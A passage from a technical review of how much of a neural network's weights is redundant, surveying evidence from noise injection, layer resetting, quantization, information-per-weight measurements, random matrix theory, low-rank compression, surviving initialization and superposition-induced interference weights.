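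Their settings probably explain part of the problem. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula for what the estimate would be if the loss were quadratic and the sampling perfect. A direction with curvature h adds

½ · nβ·h / (nβ·h + γ),

which is close to a half only if h is well above γ/nβ. Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300 and nβ = 30, so the cutoff was 10. A direction with a curvature of 0.0134 would add less than 0.001, and the estimate would mainly count the steepest directions.

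Weakening the pull toward w* would add more directions to the count, but it would also let the weights move further from w*, and Ji and colleagues report that in Pythia-1B they already move too far. Under standard settings, each weight moves by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. If the pull is strong enough to prevent this, the result depends almost entirely on the pull rather than the network. So there is still no credible figure for the effective number of weights in a large language model.

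Curvature seems to track function to some extent. Ji and colleagues measured the Fisher matrix for each of Pythia-1B's 144 attention heads and neuron blocks at 154 points in training, on a task that requires closing nested brackets. When a component's total curvature changed from one point to the next, the effect of ablating it tended to change too, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. Curvature terms linking two components also tracked how far the damage from ablating both differed from the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. Such terms might help find backup components.

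### Adding noise

A more direct way to find out how much slack the weights have is to disturb them and measure the result. If a researcher adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every weight, the expected rise in the loss for small σ is

½·σ²·(h₁ + h₂ + …).

Adding noise therefore tests the average curvature over all directions, but it is a poor guide to the most damaging change of the same size. In the ten-class classifier, the steepest direction is about 60,000 times as steep as a typical flat one.

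Urdshals and colleagues added noise proportional to each weight's size to the Pythia models and measured how much noise raised the loss by 0.5 nats. The models generally tolerated less noise the longer they had trained. The pattern was less clear when the noise had the same size for every weight, probably because the weights change in size during training.

Noise that barely affects accuracy can change which weights look removable. In *Stochastic Pruning for Neural Networks*, Avendaño Muñoz, Cohen and Omidvar (2025) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight of a ResNet18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy stayed about the same. They then deleted the smallest 90% of the weights from both the noisy and the original network, without retraining. The noisy network classified 80.9% of images correctly, compared with 29.0% for the original.

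The gain was much smaller for other networks. These figures also come from the combination of noise and sparsity that worked best in a search, and at 60% sparsity the noise slightly lowered accuracy on average. Still, two networks with almost the same accuracy and almost the same weights could have very different accuracy after pruning. In ResNet18, the gain required both deleting the weights selected using the noisy network and keeping that network's slightly altered values for the remaining weights.

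### Resetting layers

Undoing the training of a whole layer is a much larger disturbance. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained image classifiers, then reset one layer at a time to its initial random values while keeping the other layers as trained. They also tried giving the layer new random values from the same distribution.

In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, resetting the first layer to its random values from before training ruined the accuracy, but resetting any later layer did little harm. Replacing any layer with new random values reduced the network to guessing. The later layers' original values were therefore essential, presumably because the rest of the network had adapted to them, even though the changes from training were not. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not predict whether resetting it would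 do harm.

Zhang and colleagues did the same with residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its result to a running total. They also trained networks with the same blocks frozen at their random starting values, and networks without those blocks. The table gives the percentage of test images each version got wrong:

| Network and dataset | Normal training | One block reset (average) | Blocks frozen during training | Blocks left out of training |
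|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

Resetting a block does less harm in a deeper network, where each block is a smaller part of the whole. It does more harm on ImageNet, the harder dataset. ResNet152 performed considerably better on ImageNet with frozen random blocks than without those blocks, so random weights can improve performance when the rest of the network is trained with them in place.

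Zhang and colleagues found layers that could be reset one at a time, but resetting all of them at once gave poor results. When they chose the layers carefully, for example by taking every other one, they could reset up to about half together.

### Rounding weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest of a small set of values. With b bits there are 2^b possible values. If they are evenly spaced with a gap Δ, the mean squared rounding error is about Δ²/12. Removing one bit doubles the gap, which quadruples the squared error. The rise in loss also quadruples, as long as the quadratic approximation holds.

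Rounding from 16 bits to 8 barely reduces a network's performance if the method handles a few extreme values separately. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) kept calculations involving unusually large inputs at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 8. Below 8 bits, the choice of method matters more. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) introduced *GPTQ*, which rounds weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, as SparseGPT does when it deletes weights.

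Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*, trained models from the start to work with weights of only −1, 0 or 1, which take log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits each.

| Bits per weight | Model | Method | Perplexity with 16 or more bits | Perplexity with fewer bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 billion weights | LLM.int8() | 12.45 | 12.45 |
| 4 | OPT-175B | nearest value | 8.34 | 10.54 |
| 4 | OPT-175B | GPTQ | 8.34 | 8.37 |
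| 3 | OPT-175B | nearest value | 8.34 | about 7,300 |
| 3 | OPT-175B | GPTQ | 8.34 | 8.68 |
| 1.58 | 3 billion weights | trained with three values | 10.04 | 9.91 |

Rounding OPT-175B's weights to the nearest 4-bit value raised its loss by 0.23 nats. The quadratic rule predicts a rise of about 0.9 nats at 3 bits, but the actual rise was 6.8 nats. The rounding errors at 3 bits are far too large for the curvature around the trained weights to predict their effect.

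GPTQ kept the rise in loss at 3 bits to 0.04 nats. As it rounds each weight, it adjusts later ones so that the combined error falls mostly in directions that hardly affect the layer's output. This reduces the damage without a finer rounding grid, because a large error in a flat direction can do less harm than a small one in a steep direction.

Exact symmetries can also reduce rounding error. If two weights are 10 and 1, the rounding grid has to extend to 10. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives about 7.8 and 6.4, so a grid with the same number of values can be finer. *GaugeQuant* (2026) searches for such rotations between the value and output matrices of attention heads. The rotated model computes exactly the same function as the original before rounding, so any difference between them after rounding comes from the choice of coordinates.

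The three-value model averaged 50.2% on common-sense and reading tests, compared with 49.7% for the ordinary model. But the two models were trained separately, and the first learned to work with only three values, so the result does not mean that an ordinary model's weights contain only 1.58 useful bits each. Rounding Felicio's models to 2 bits after training changed their top choice almost everywhere. The difference resembles the one between training a lottery ticket and pruning a trained network.

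### More training leaves less room for rounding

Urdshals and colleagues also rounded Pythia models saved at different points in training. For each one, they found the smallest number of rounding values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5 nats. Models saved later in training needed more values.

Over much of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated learning coefficient, with an R² of at least 0.98. Singular learning theory predicts that a larger learning coefficient λ requires finer rounding, because the region of low loss is smaller. But both quantities rise steadily during training, so the close fit is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks.

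Other experiments also provide evidence for the effect of training itself. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that the damage from rounding after training grows with the amount of training data per weight, and that further training can eventually make the rounded model worse. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion from more than 1,500 rounded models in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*. The comparison of OPT and LLaMA models suggested the same effect for pruning, but the rounding experiments are more convincing because they follow the same kind of model through training.

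A likely reason is that a model that has learned more stores more information in the same number of weights, so each weight must be more precise. Knowing how much information a weight can hold would help test this explanation.

### How much information a weight stores

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, measured how much factual information language models store. They invented large numbers of people, gave each a random birth date, university, employer and so on, and trained language models on their biographies. Because the facts were random, Allen-Zhu and Li knew exactly how many bits were needed to specify them. They calculated a lower bound on how many of those bits a model had stored from how well it predicted each fact.

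Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits of factual information per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits after training did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to about 0.7 bits per weight. Models filled to capacity with facts are therefore much more sensitive to 4-bit rounding than OPT-175B seemed to be, which fits the idea that heavily trained models need more of their weights' precision.

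In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences of tokens. These contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The number of bits memorized is the amount by which the model shortens the best description of the sequences. As the training set grew, this number rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the limit only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

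These limits are about 13% and 23% of the 16 bits that each weight usually occupies. They measure how much information training stores in a network, averaged over all its weights. They do not show that the other bits are useless for retrieving that information, or how the information is distributed among the weights. An average of 2 bits per weight could mean that every weight holds 2 bits, or that a quarter of them hold 8 and the rest hold none.

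### Why most bits can be spare when few weights are

Rounding results favor spreading bits evenly across the weights. Suppose the weights in a matrix follow a bell curve centered on zero, and there is room for an average of 4 bits per weight instead of 16. Keeping the largest quarter of the weights at 16 bits and deleting the rest removes about 28% of the sum of the squared weights, even without counting the bits needed to record which weights remain. Rounding every weight to one of 16 evenly spaced values, with the best spacing, gives squared errors that total only about 1.2% of that sum.

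If the loss is about equally sensitive to every weight, and the errors do not reinforce or cancel one another, deleting weights does about 24 times as much damage as rounding them for the same saving in storage. This is because deletion discards even the few bits that record a weight's sign and rough size, which determine most of its effect.

In the extreme case, every weight in a network is either 1 or −1. Each weight can then be stored in one bit instead of the usual 16, but it may be impossible to delete any of them without changing what the network computes.

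## What low-rank compression and random matrix theory find

Low-rank compression removes directions from a weight matrix, while pruning removes weights and rounding removes bits. It can therefore find redundancy in a matrix that has no removable weights, such as the 2 × 2 matrix of ones, which maps one of its two input directions to zero. Some researchers use random matrix theory to judge, from the weights alone, which directions training created and which are random.

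### Splitting a matrix into pieces

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces,

W = s₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece of the singular value decomposition takes the input's component along a direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value sᵢ, and outputs the result along a direction uᵢ. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. A 768 × 3,072 matrix has 768 pieces.

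The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared weights, so each piece's share of that total is its own squared singular value. Keeping only the k largest pieces gives the rank-k matrix closest to the original.

The share of pieces removed is larger than the share of storage saved. Storing k pieces of an m × n matrix takes k·(m + n) numbers instead of m·n. For a 768 × 3,072 matrix, the break-even point is 614 of the 768 pieces, so compression saves storage only when more than a fifth of the pieces are removed, compared with more than half for a square matrix.

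### The singular values of a random matrix

Because training starts from random weights, researchers often model a trained matrix as

W = S + R,

where S is a learned part with few pieces and R is random. Nobody can predict R's individual weights, but the overall distribution of its singular values is predictable. Suppose R has n rows and m columns, with m no larger than n, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ/√n. If R is large, nearly all its singular values lie between

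x_min = σ(1 − √q) and x_max = σ(1 + √q), where q = m/n.

The Marchenko-Pastur law, from 1967, gives their density between those limits:

g(x) = √((x² − x_min²)(x_max² − x²)) / (π·q·σ²·x).

For a square matrix with σ = 1, this simplifies to √(4 − x²)/π for x between 0 and 2. For a random matrix four times as long as it is wide, the singular values run from 0.5 to 1.5, so none are near zero.

Researchers fit this curve to the bulk of a trained matrix's singular values and treat any value above the curve's upper edge as learned.

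The bulk can account for nearly all of the sum of a matrix's squared weights and still have little effect. In a 1,000 × 1,000 random matrix with σ = 1, the squared weights add up to about 1,000. A learned piece of strength 5 adds only 25, or 2.4% of the new total. But for an input of length 1 along the learned piece's input direction, that piece produces an output of length 5 in a single direction, while the random matrix R produces an output of length about 1 spread over all 1,000 directions, or about 0.03 in each.

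### Learned pieces that the bulk hides

Adding R changes the singular values of S and tilts its directions. In a square matrix with σ = 1, a learned piece of strength θ greater than 1 shows up at

θ + 1/θ,

and the squared overlap between its true direction and the visible one is 1 − 1/θ². An overlap of 1 means that the two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

| Strength of the learned piece | Where it appears (the bulk ends at 2) | Squared overlap |
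|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | nowhere | 0 |

A piece of strength 1.5 produces a separate singular value, but that component carries only 2.17 × 0.56 ≈ 1.2 of the strength along the original directions. The remaining fifth is spread through the bulk, so deleting the bulk deletes it too. A piece of strength 0.8 produces no separate singular value. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of threshold, called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, for the numbers passing through a network.

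In *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025) give the threshold for other shapes as σ·q^¼. They also tested the overlap formula on simulated 500 × 1,000 matrices with learned pieces of strength 3 and 2. The formula predicted squared overlaps of 0.940 and 0.861, and the measured averages were 0.941 and 0.860.

A piece below the threshold can still be useful to the network. The threshold applies to an observer who has only the matrix and doesn't know which directions to look in, but the next layer may have learned to read the piece's output direction. If the input has length 1 and lies along the piece's input direction, that layer would receive 0.8 from the piece and typically about 0.03 from R, a ratio of 25 to 1. A bulk that looks random may therefore contain weak mechanisms that work well.

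Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, consider an extreme case in which a network learns to copy another network that has the same design and random weights. The weights of a perfect copy would pass every test for randomness, even though training had determined all of them.

### Evidence from image networks

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the singular values of small or old networks such as LeNet5 divided clearly into a bulk and a few large values. In AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large network they examined, the values trailed off gradually in a heavy tail, with no cutoff that separated signal from noise.

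Training settings also affect how random a matrix looks. When Martin and Mahoney reduced the number of examples per training step from 500 to 2, the matrices of a small image classifier gradually changed from random-looking to heavy-tailed, and its accuracy on new images rose.

Thamm and colleagues disagree about the tail. In most of the networks they tested, it did not follow a power law, the usual mathematical form of a heavy tail. They also tested whether the gaps between neighboring singular values matched those of a random matrix, and whether the entries of each singular direction followed a bell curve, as they would in a random matrix. Most of the spectrum passed both tests, even in AlexNet and VGG19, and the directions that failed belonged to the largest singular values.

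A piece can pass these tests and still be useful, so the same group tried deleting pieces. In *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022), Staats, Thamm and Rosenow trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest. In one layer of a small convolutional network, they could remove about 90% of the singular values before training accuracy dropped sharply.

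When the training labels were entirely random, the drop came after only about 30%. The network had stored the memorized labels mainly in pieces of intermediate size, whose directions still passed the test for randomness. This is direct evidence that part of a matrix can look random and still contain learned information.

Deleting those pieces helped some networks trained with partly wrong labels. Staats and colleagues removed small and intermediate pieces and shrank the large ones to undo the effect of the bulk, like moving 2.17 back to 1.5. This filter improved those networks' accuracy on new images by up to 6%, similar to the effect of pruning under label noise. It did not help networks trained for much longer, in which signal and noise seemed to have mixed. It also did not improve the test accuracy of VGG19, which was trained on ordinary labels.

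Nishikawa and colleagues compared two ways of fitting the bulk in small image networks. In a layer with 512 singular values, they counted 20 above the bulk's edge with one method and 17 with the other after training on handwritten digits, and 95 and 112 after training on CIFAR-10. By this measure, 78% to 97% of the singular values were noise. But when they deleted all the singular values inside the bulk of one digit classifier, its accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.2%, more than tripling its errors.

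The same approach failed on a larger network. In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks*, Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2025) found that on average about 89% of the singular values in the matrices of a vision transformer (the design behind current language models, applied to images) lay below the upper edge. Deleting small singular values damaged the network so much that they left this step out of their method. Instead, they deleted small individual weights and used the fit to the bulk to decide how heavily to prune each matrix. Removing about 30% of the weights this way lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points before any fine-tuning.

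Berlyand and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to conflict with this result. If training penalizes the sum of the squared weights, the random part R vanishes as a very wide network approaches a minimum. Removing R would barely change the network's outputs but would lower the penalty, so a network that still contained R could not be at a minimum.

The theorem assumes that R is independent noise and that every learned piece is strong enough to stand out. In a real network, later layers may have adapted to the random part, and learned pieces may be weak. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko--Pastur Distribution* (2026) calls the split into signal and noise a modeling device and does not claim that trained vision transformers have this form. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) treats the upper edge as a rough indicator and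 does not assume that everything below it is noise.

### Small singular values in transformers

In language models, some of the smallest singular values matter more than larger ones. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examined BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. The attention heads' query matrices had many singular values above the random bulk, while their output matrices were close to the random prediction.

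Several matrices that are longer than they are wide also had singular values below the bulk's lower edge. A random matrix would not produce these, so training must have pushed them down. The input directions of both these small singular values and the largest ones were unusually well aligned with the directions in which the layer's real inputs vary. In Pythia's neuron layers, this alignment appeared within the first 1,000 training steps for large singular values and only late in training for small ones.

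To test whether these pieces mattered, Staats and colleagues sorted each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups by size. They deleted one group at a time from all Pythia matrices of one type and measured perplexity. Deleting the largest tenth did the most harm. But in the matrices that lead into and out of the neurons, deleting the smallest tenth did more harm than deleting some of the middle groups.

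A likely reason is that a piece with a small singular value can still contribute a lot if its input is large. Magnitude pruning fails in large language models for the same reason.

Staats and colleagues also argue that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions, deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning had no clear effect on the final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards lowered it sharply.

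But the comparison is uneven, because in the first case other pieces could compensate during fine-tuning, as other weights do when a network is retrained after pruning. The Pythia experiment also suggests that small singular values can matter without fine-tuning.

### Deletions that improve answers

Deleting pieces of a weight matrix can improve a language model's answers to some questions while making it worse at predicting ordinary text. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) kept only the largest pieces of one matrix in a trained model, a method they call LASER. For each model and task, they searched over matrices, layers and amounts of reduction, chose the best combination on 20% of the questions, and tested it on the rest.

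| Model | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | recalling facts (CounterFact) | 13.1% | 24.0% | 5.78 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | questions with longer answers (HotPotQA) | 19.6% | 19.5% | 3.40 | 3.39 |
| GPT-J | inferring gender from a biography | 70.9% | 97.5% | 3.86 | 4.20 |
| Llama 2 7B | recalling facts (CounterFact) | 35.6% | 37.6% | 3.61 | 3.49 |
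| Llama 2 7B | epistemic reasoning | 44.8% | 63.4% | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The largest gains came from compressing neuron matrices in later layers, sometimes by removing well over 90% of their components. Compressing early layers in the same way usually did harm.

On GPT-J's training text, reducing the rank of a neuron input matrix raised perplexity from 4.8 to 5.0, an increase in loss of about 0.04 nats. The removed components therefore helped the model predict ordinary text.

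Sharma and colleagues found that most of the questions GPT-J answered correctly only after the deletion concerned facts that rarely appear in the training data. The original model had often answered them with a common word such as "the" or "of". With only the small pieces of the matrix, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right kind. The researchers suggest that the large and small pieces produce conflicting answers, which combine into a generic word.

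A push toward common words would also explain the rise in perplexity, since common words are usually a good guess. On this reading, the small pieces are useful on average, so they are not noise, even though they harm the answers to some questions by obscuring rare facts.

### Compression that takes the inputs into account

Ordinary SVD compression keeps the components of a matrix with the largest singular values, even if they contribute little to the output on real inputs. Suppose a matrix multiplies x₁ by 3 and x₂ by 1, where x₁ is typically about 0.1 and x₂ about 10. Compressing the matrix to one component with ordinary SVD keeps the first and loses an output of about 10. Keeping the second would lose only about 0.3.

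Activation-aware compression chooses which pieces of a weight matrix W to keep by how much they affect its output on real inputs. Like SparseGPT, it looks for a replacement W′ that minimizes the output error on sample text, ‖WX − W′X‖², where X holds the matrix's inputs, but it requires W′ to have low rank instead of many zeros.

*SVD-LLM* (2024) does this by finding a square matrix C such that CCᵀ = XXᵀ, applying the SVD to WC instead of W, deleting the smallest pieces, and multiplying the result by C⁻¹ to undo the scaling. As *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) explains, the output error ‖WX − W′X‖ equals ‖WC − W′C‖, so keeping the largest pieces of WC gives the smallest possible output error for that rank. In the example, C multiplies x₁ by 0.1 and x₂ by 10, so the singular values of WC are 0.3 and 10, and the method keeps the piece that contributes more to the output.

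This preserves more of the model's behavior because later layers receive only the matrix's outputs on inputs that occur. An error in a direction that no input takes never reaches them. *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (2026) compares SVD-LLM on Pythia-1.4B with a method that reproduces the weights 37% more accurately. That method's perplexity was 3.2 times SVD-LLM's, and its error in the layers' outputs was 3.0 times as high.

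A layer's output error is still an imperfect guide, because the rest of the model may depend heavily on some outputs and hardly at all on others. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) also weights each part by its estimated influence. Its method consistently outperforms SVD-LLM, and the margin widens as compression increases.

Even so, low-rank methods cannot compress language models much without making them considerably worse. LLaMA-7B's perplexity rose from 5.68 to 11.99 when it was compressed with AIR to 60% of its original number of parameters, each rounded to 4 bits. Pruning half the individual weights with Wanda raised it only to 7.26, and rounding probably accounts for only a small part of the difference. *LACE-SVD* (2026) reports that removing 40% of the parameters lowered average accuracy by 23.1% with its own method and by 28.9% with SVD-LLM. According to *AA-SVD*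 (2026), SVD-LLM and an older method produce essentially useless versions of LLaMA-7B at 40% of the original size, though newer methods still produce working ones.

The choice of sample text matters here too. In *Swift-SVD* (2026), a model compressed using web pages had significantly higher perplexity on Wikipedia articles and instructions.

### Dimensions that the data leave unused

Image classifiers appear to have more directions they don't need. Nearly every singular value of their trained matrices is above zero, so the weights seem to use every available dimension. In *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, Garg, Koguchi and colleagues (2024) measured how many of those dimensions matter on real data.

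For each layer, these Apple researchers found the directions in which its inputs and outputs vary most. They then dropped as many of the less active directions as they could without lowering validation accuracy by more than 0.1%. If P_in and P_out are the projections that keep only the remaining input and output directions, the new matrix is

W′ = P_out·W·P_in,

and its rank is the layer's utilized rank. Because the small losses in accuracy add up over many layers, Garg and colleagues fine-tuned the networks afterwards. The table shows results for ImageNet, with ranks as an average percentage of the maximum.

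| Network | Rank of the original weights | Utilized rank | Parameters kept | Change in accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 81% | 20% | 25% | none |
| ViT-B/16 | 94% | 35% | 48% | −0.2 points |
| ResNet50 | 99% | 60% | 83% | −0.7 points |
| DeiT-Tiny | 98% | 86% | 99% | −0.3 points |

These percentages depend on the tolerance. ViT-B/16 kept 76% of its parameters with a limit of 0.01% per step and 31% with a limit of 0.5%. The percentages also depend on how large the network is for its task. VGG11 and VGG19 started with 9 million and 20 million parameters, and after compression for CIFAR-10 both had about 2.5 million.

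A dimension that a network doesn't use on ImageNet may be useful for other images. A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet used 35% of its dimensions on that dataset, while one pretrained on a broader collection of images, with its layers then frozen, used 69%. General text probably varies in more ways than ImageNet images, which may be one reason language models tolerate less low-rank compression.

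Random starting values could also persist in unused dimensions. In plain gradient descent, the change to a matrix is built from the inputs it receives, so if those inputs never have a component in some direction, training doesn't change the matrix's response to that direction. Only weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, would change it.

### How much of the initial randomness survives

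Most language models train with an optimizer called AdamW, which combines weight decay with a step based on the gradient. As *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) sets out, each step computes

new weight = (1 − η·λ) · old weight − η · (gradient step),

where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Every step multiplies what remains of the starting value by 1 − ηλ. After the whole run, the share that remains is about

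exp(−Σ η·λ),

with the sum taken over all steps. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) describes the trained weights as a moving average of past updates, in which the influence of early updates fades exponentially.

*Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical weight decay for language models. If the learning rate falls along a cosine curve from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to a tenth of that over 100,000 steps, its average is 1.65 × 10⁻⁴. The sum of learning rate times weight decay over all steps is then 1.65 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 × 100,000 = 1.65, so about 19% of each starting value remains (exp(−1.65) ≈ 0.19). With the same settings, 20,000 steps would leave 72%, and 500,000 steps would leave 0.03%.

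The formula holds only if weight decay is applied separately from the gradient step, as in AdamW. It fails if the decay is a penalty in the loss, because the optimizer then rescales the decay along with the gradient.

Large models that train for a long time probably keep very little of their initial weights. *Power Lines* (2025) expresses the averaging period as a fraction τ of the training run and proposes that the best τ shrinks as models train on more tokens per weight. At a constant learning rate, the share of the initial weights that remains is exp(−1/τ), or about 0.005% when τ is 0.1.

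The random-looking bulk of a trained matrix may not consist of its starting values. If 19% of each starting value remains after training and the weights are about as large as they were at the start, those remnants account for only 0.19², or about 4%, of the sum of the squared weights. Training also adds randomness, because each step uses a random batch of examples.

Starting values can also affect the final weights indirectly, by influencing the gradient steps. Sakai and Ichikawa found that most weights keep their initial sign, which might reflect this influence. But their language model trained for only 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, so even a weight decay of 0.1 would have left 86% of each starting value. The result is therefore weak evidence about long runs.

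*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that after language models had trained on about 10 billion tokens of web text, statistical tests could still match each one to its own random starting state, with p-values below 0.01. It reports that the method also works for models with 7 billion weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), which studies image classifiers, cites separate work finding that language models can retain traces of their random seed.

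Traces of a network's initialization can be detectable after training even when almost none of it remains in the weights. Across a million weights, a correlation of 0.01 between the starting and final values would be ten times the typical chance correlation, but the starting values would explain only 0.01% of the variation in the final ones. These studies show that some trace of initialization survives, but they don't measure how much. Correlating each matrix's first and last saved versions would measure this more directly, and it is possible with Pythia because its saved checkpoints include the untrained model.

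Randomness that survives training may be important to the network. Staats and colleagues demonstrated this in an appendix to *Small Singular Values Matter*, using two small networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. One was trained normally and reached 53.5% accuracy. The other was trained with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values and reached 46%. They then removed singular components that made up 80% of the sum of the singular values in those two layers. The normally trained network still reached 50% accuracy, but the other fell to random guessing, because its frozen layers contained only initial randomness and its later layers had learned to depend on the details of that randomness.

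## Connections that exist only because features overlap

Leftover randomness and superposition are two possible reasons a network contains connections that serve no purpose. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which creates connections between unrelated features. Some of these connections are larger than the useful ones.

### How overlap creates connections

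A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". In the standard picture, each feature has its own direction in the network's internal lists of numbers, and each list is the sum of the directions of the features present. A list of m numbers can hold at most m perpendicular directions, so if there are more than m features, some directions must overlap. As Shi, Li and colleagues explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), reading out one feature then also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is present.

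Suppose five features share two dimensions, with directions of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbors and −0.81 for features two places apart. Let W be the 2 × 5 matrix that compresses the five features into two numbers, and let its transpose Wᵀ expand them again. Through the product WᵀW, feature 1 affects the five outputs with strengths

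1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31.

These strengths are virtual weights, the direct effects of one interpretable unit on another, computed by multiplying the matrices between them. A network that only has to copy its five features needs five virtual weights of 1, one from each feature to itself. The other 20 exist because the directions overlap. W has only 10 adjustable numbers, so training cannot set all 25 virtual weights independently.

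The network can remove most of the errors by subtracting 0.31 from every output and replacing negative results with zero. If only feature 1 is present, its own output is 0.69 and the other four are zero. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, they nearly cancel each other, and the only nonzero output is 0.31 for feature 2, which is absent. This works well when features are rare. If each one is present on 2% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on only about 0.4% of inputs.

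### A toy model with a known answer

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied larger networks of this kind, with the output

x′ = max(0, WᵀWx + b),

where b is a list of constants. In their first network, 100 features share 20 dimensions. It has 10,000 virtual weights, and the copying task needs only 100 of them.

Interference can be defined in two ways. Under the first definition, it is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, which is the value it would have if the network's features did not have to share dimensions. A virtual weight of 0.7 with an ideal value of 1 therefore contains −0.3 of interference. The second definition counts a whole virtual weight as interference if deleting it leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. Under this definition, the weight of 0.7 would not be interference at all if deleting it raised the loss.

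Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply to a large model. Ten million features would have 100 trillion virtual weights between them, and the second definition requires a separate test of each one. Olah and colleagues therefore tried measures that are easier to compute, such as a weight's size, its average effect and how often it has any effect. These were much better at capturing most of the total benefit to the loss than at finding every useful weight.

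Training the network twice from different random starting values also helps separate the wanted weights from the interference weights. The wanted weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

In the copying network, the wanted weights are easy to recognize. To make the problem more realistic, Olah and colleagues squeezed 128 features into 16 dimensions and trained the network to imitate a sparse set of random connections between them. The wanted and unwanted weights now overlapped so much in size that no cutoff could separate them. A language model they had studied earlier showed a similar overlap. They took the toy result from a network that had not finished training, because they found no version that kept all the realistic properties they wanted until the end.

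Deleting interference weights can improve a network. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reproduces the toy model and ranks its virtual weights with a learned score. Keeping only the highest-ranked weights gave a lower test loss than keeping all of them.

Overlap does the least harm between features that never occur together, because the connection between them never causes an error. In another of Olah and colleagues' toy networks, features came from two groups that were never active at the same time. The virtual weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative. Someone reading the weights would see strong connections that have no effect on any real input.

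Compression also means that a network's weights are not always the sum of the weights of its separate circuits. Suppose two features share one dimension, one as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but adding the two circuits' weights would give 4. Olah and colleagues point out that some methods for splitting weights into parts, including an early form of parameter decomposition, assume that the circuits' weights sum to the network's weights.

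### A language model rewritten as 331 million connections

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson looked for the same phenomenon in a language model trained on real text and code. The model has one layer, 2.9 million weights, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and internal lists of 256 numbers. It lacks the normalization steps that rescale these lists in most language models, so multiplying its matrices gives exact virtual weights.

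The model's neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Turner and colleagues replaced them with a transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates the neurons using 4,096 features, few of which are active at once. A correction term makes up for the transcoder's errors, but they did not score this term.

The rewritten model takes 5,120 possible inputs, one for each token and one for each of 1,024 positions in the text. It has four attention heads. Multiplying the numbers of units at the two ends of each kind of connection gives these totals:

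| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to next-token score | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to next-token score | 16.8 million |
| Earlier input to next-token score, through attention | 83.9 million |
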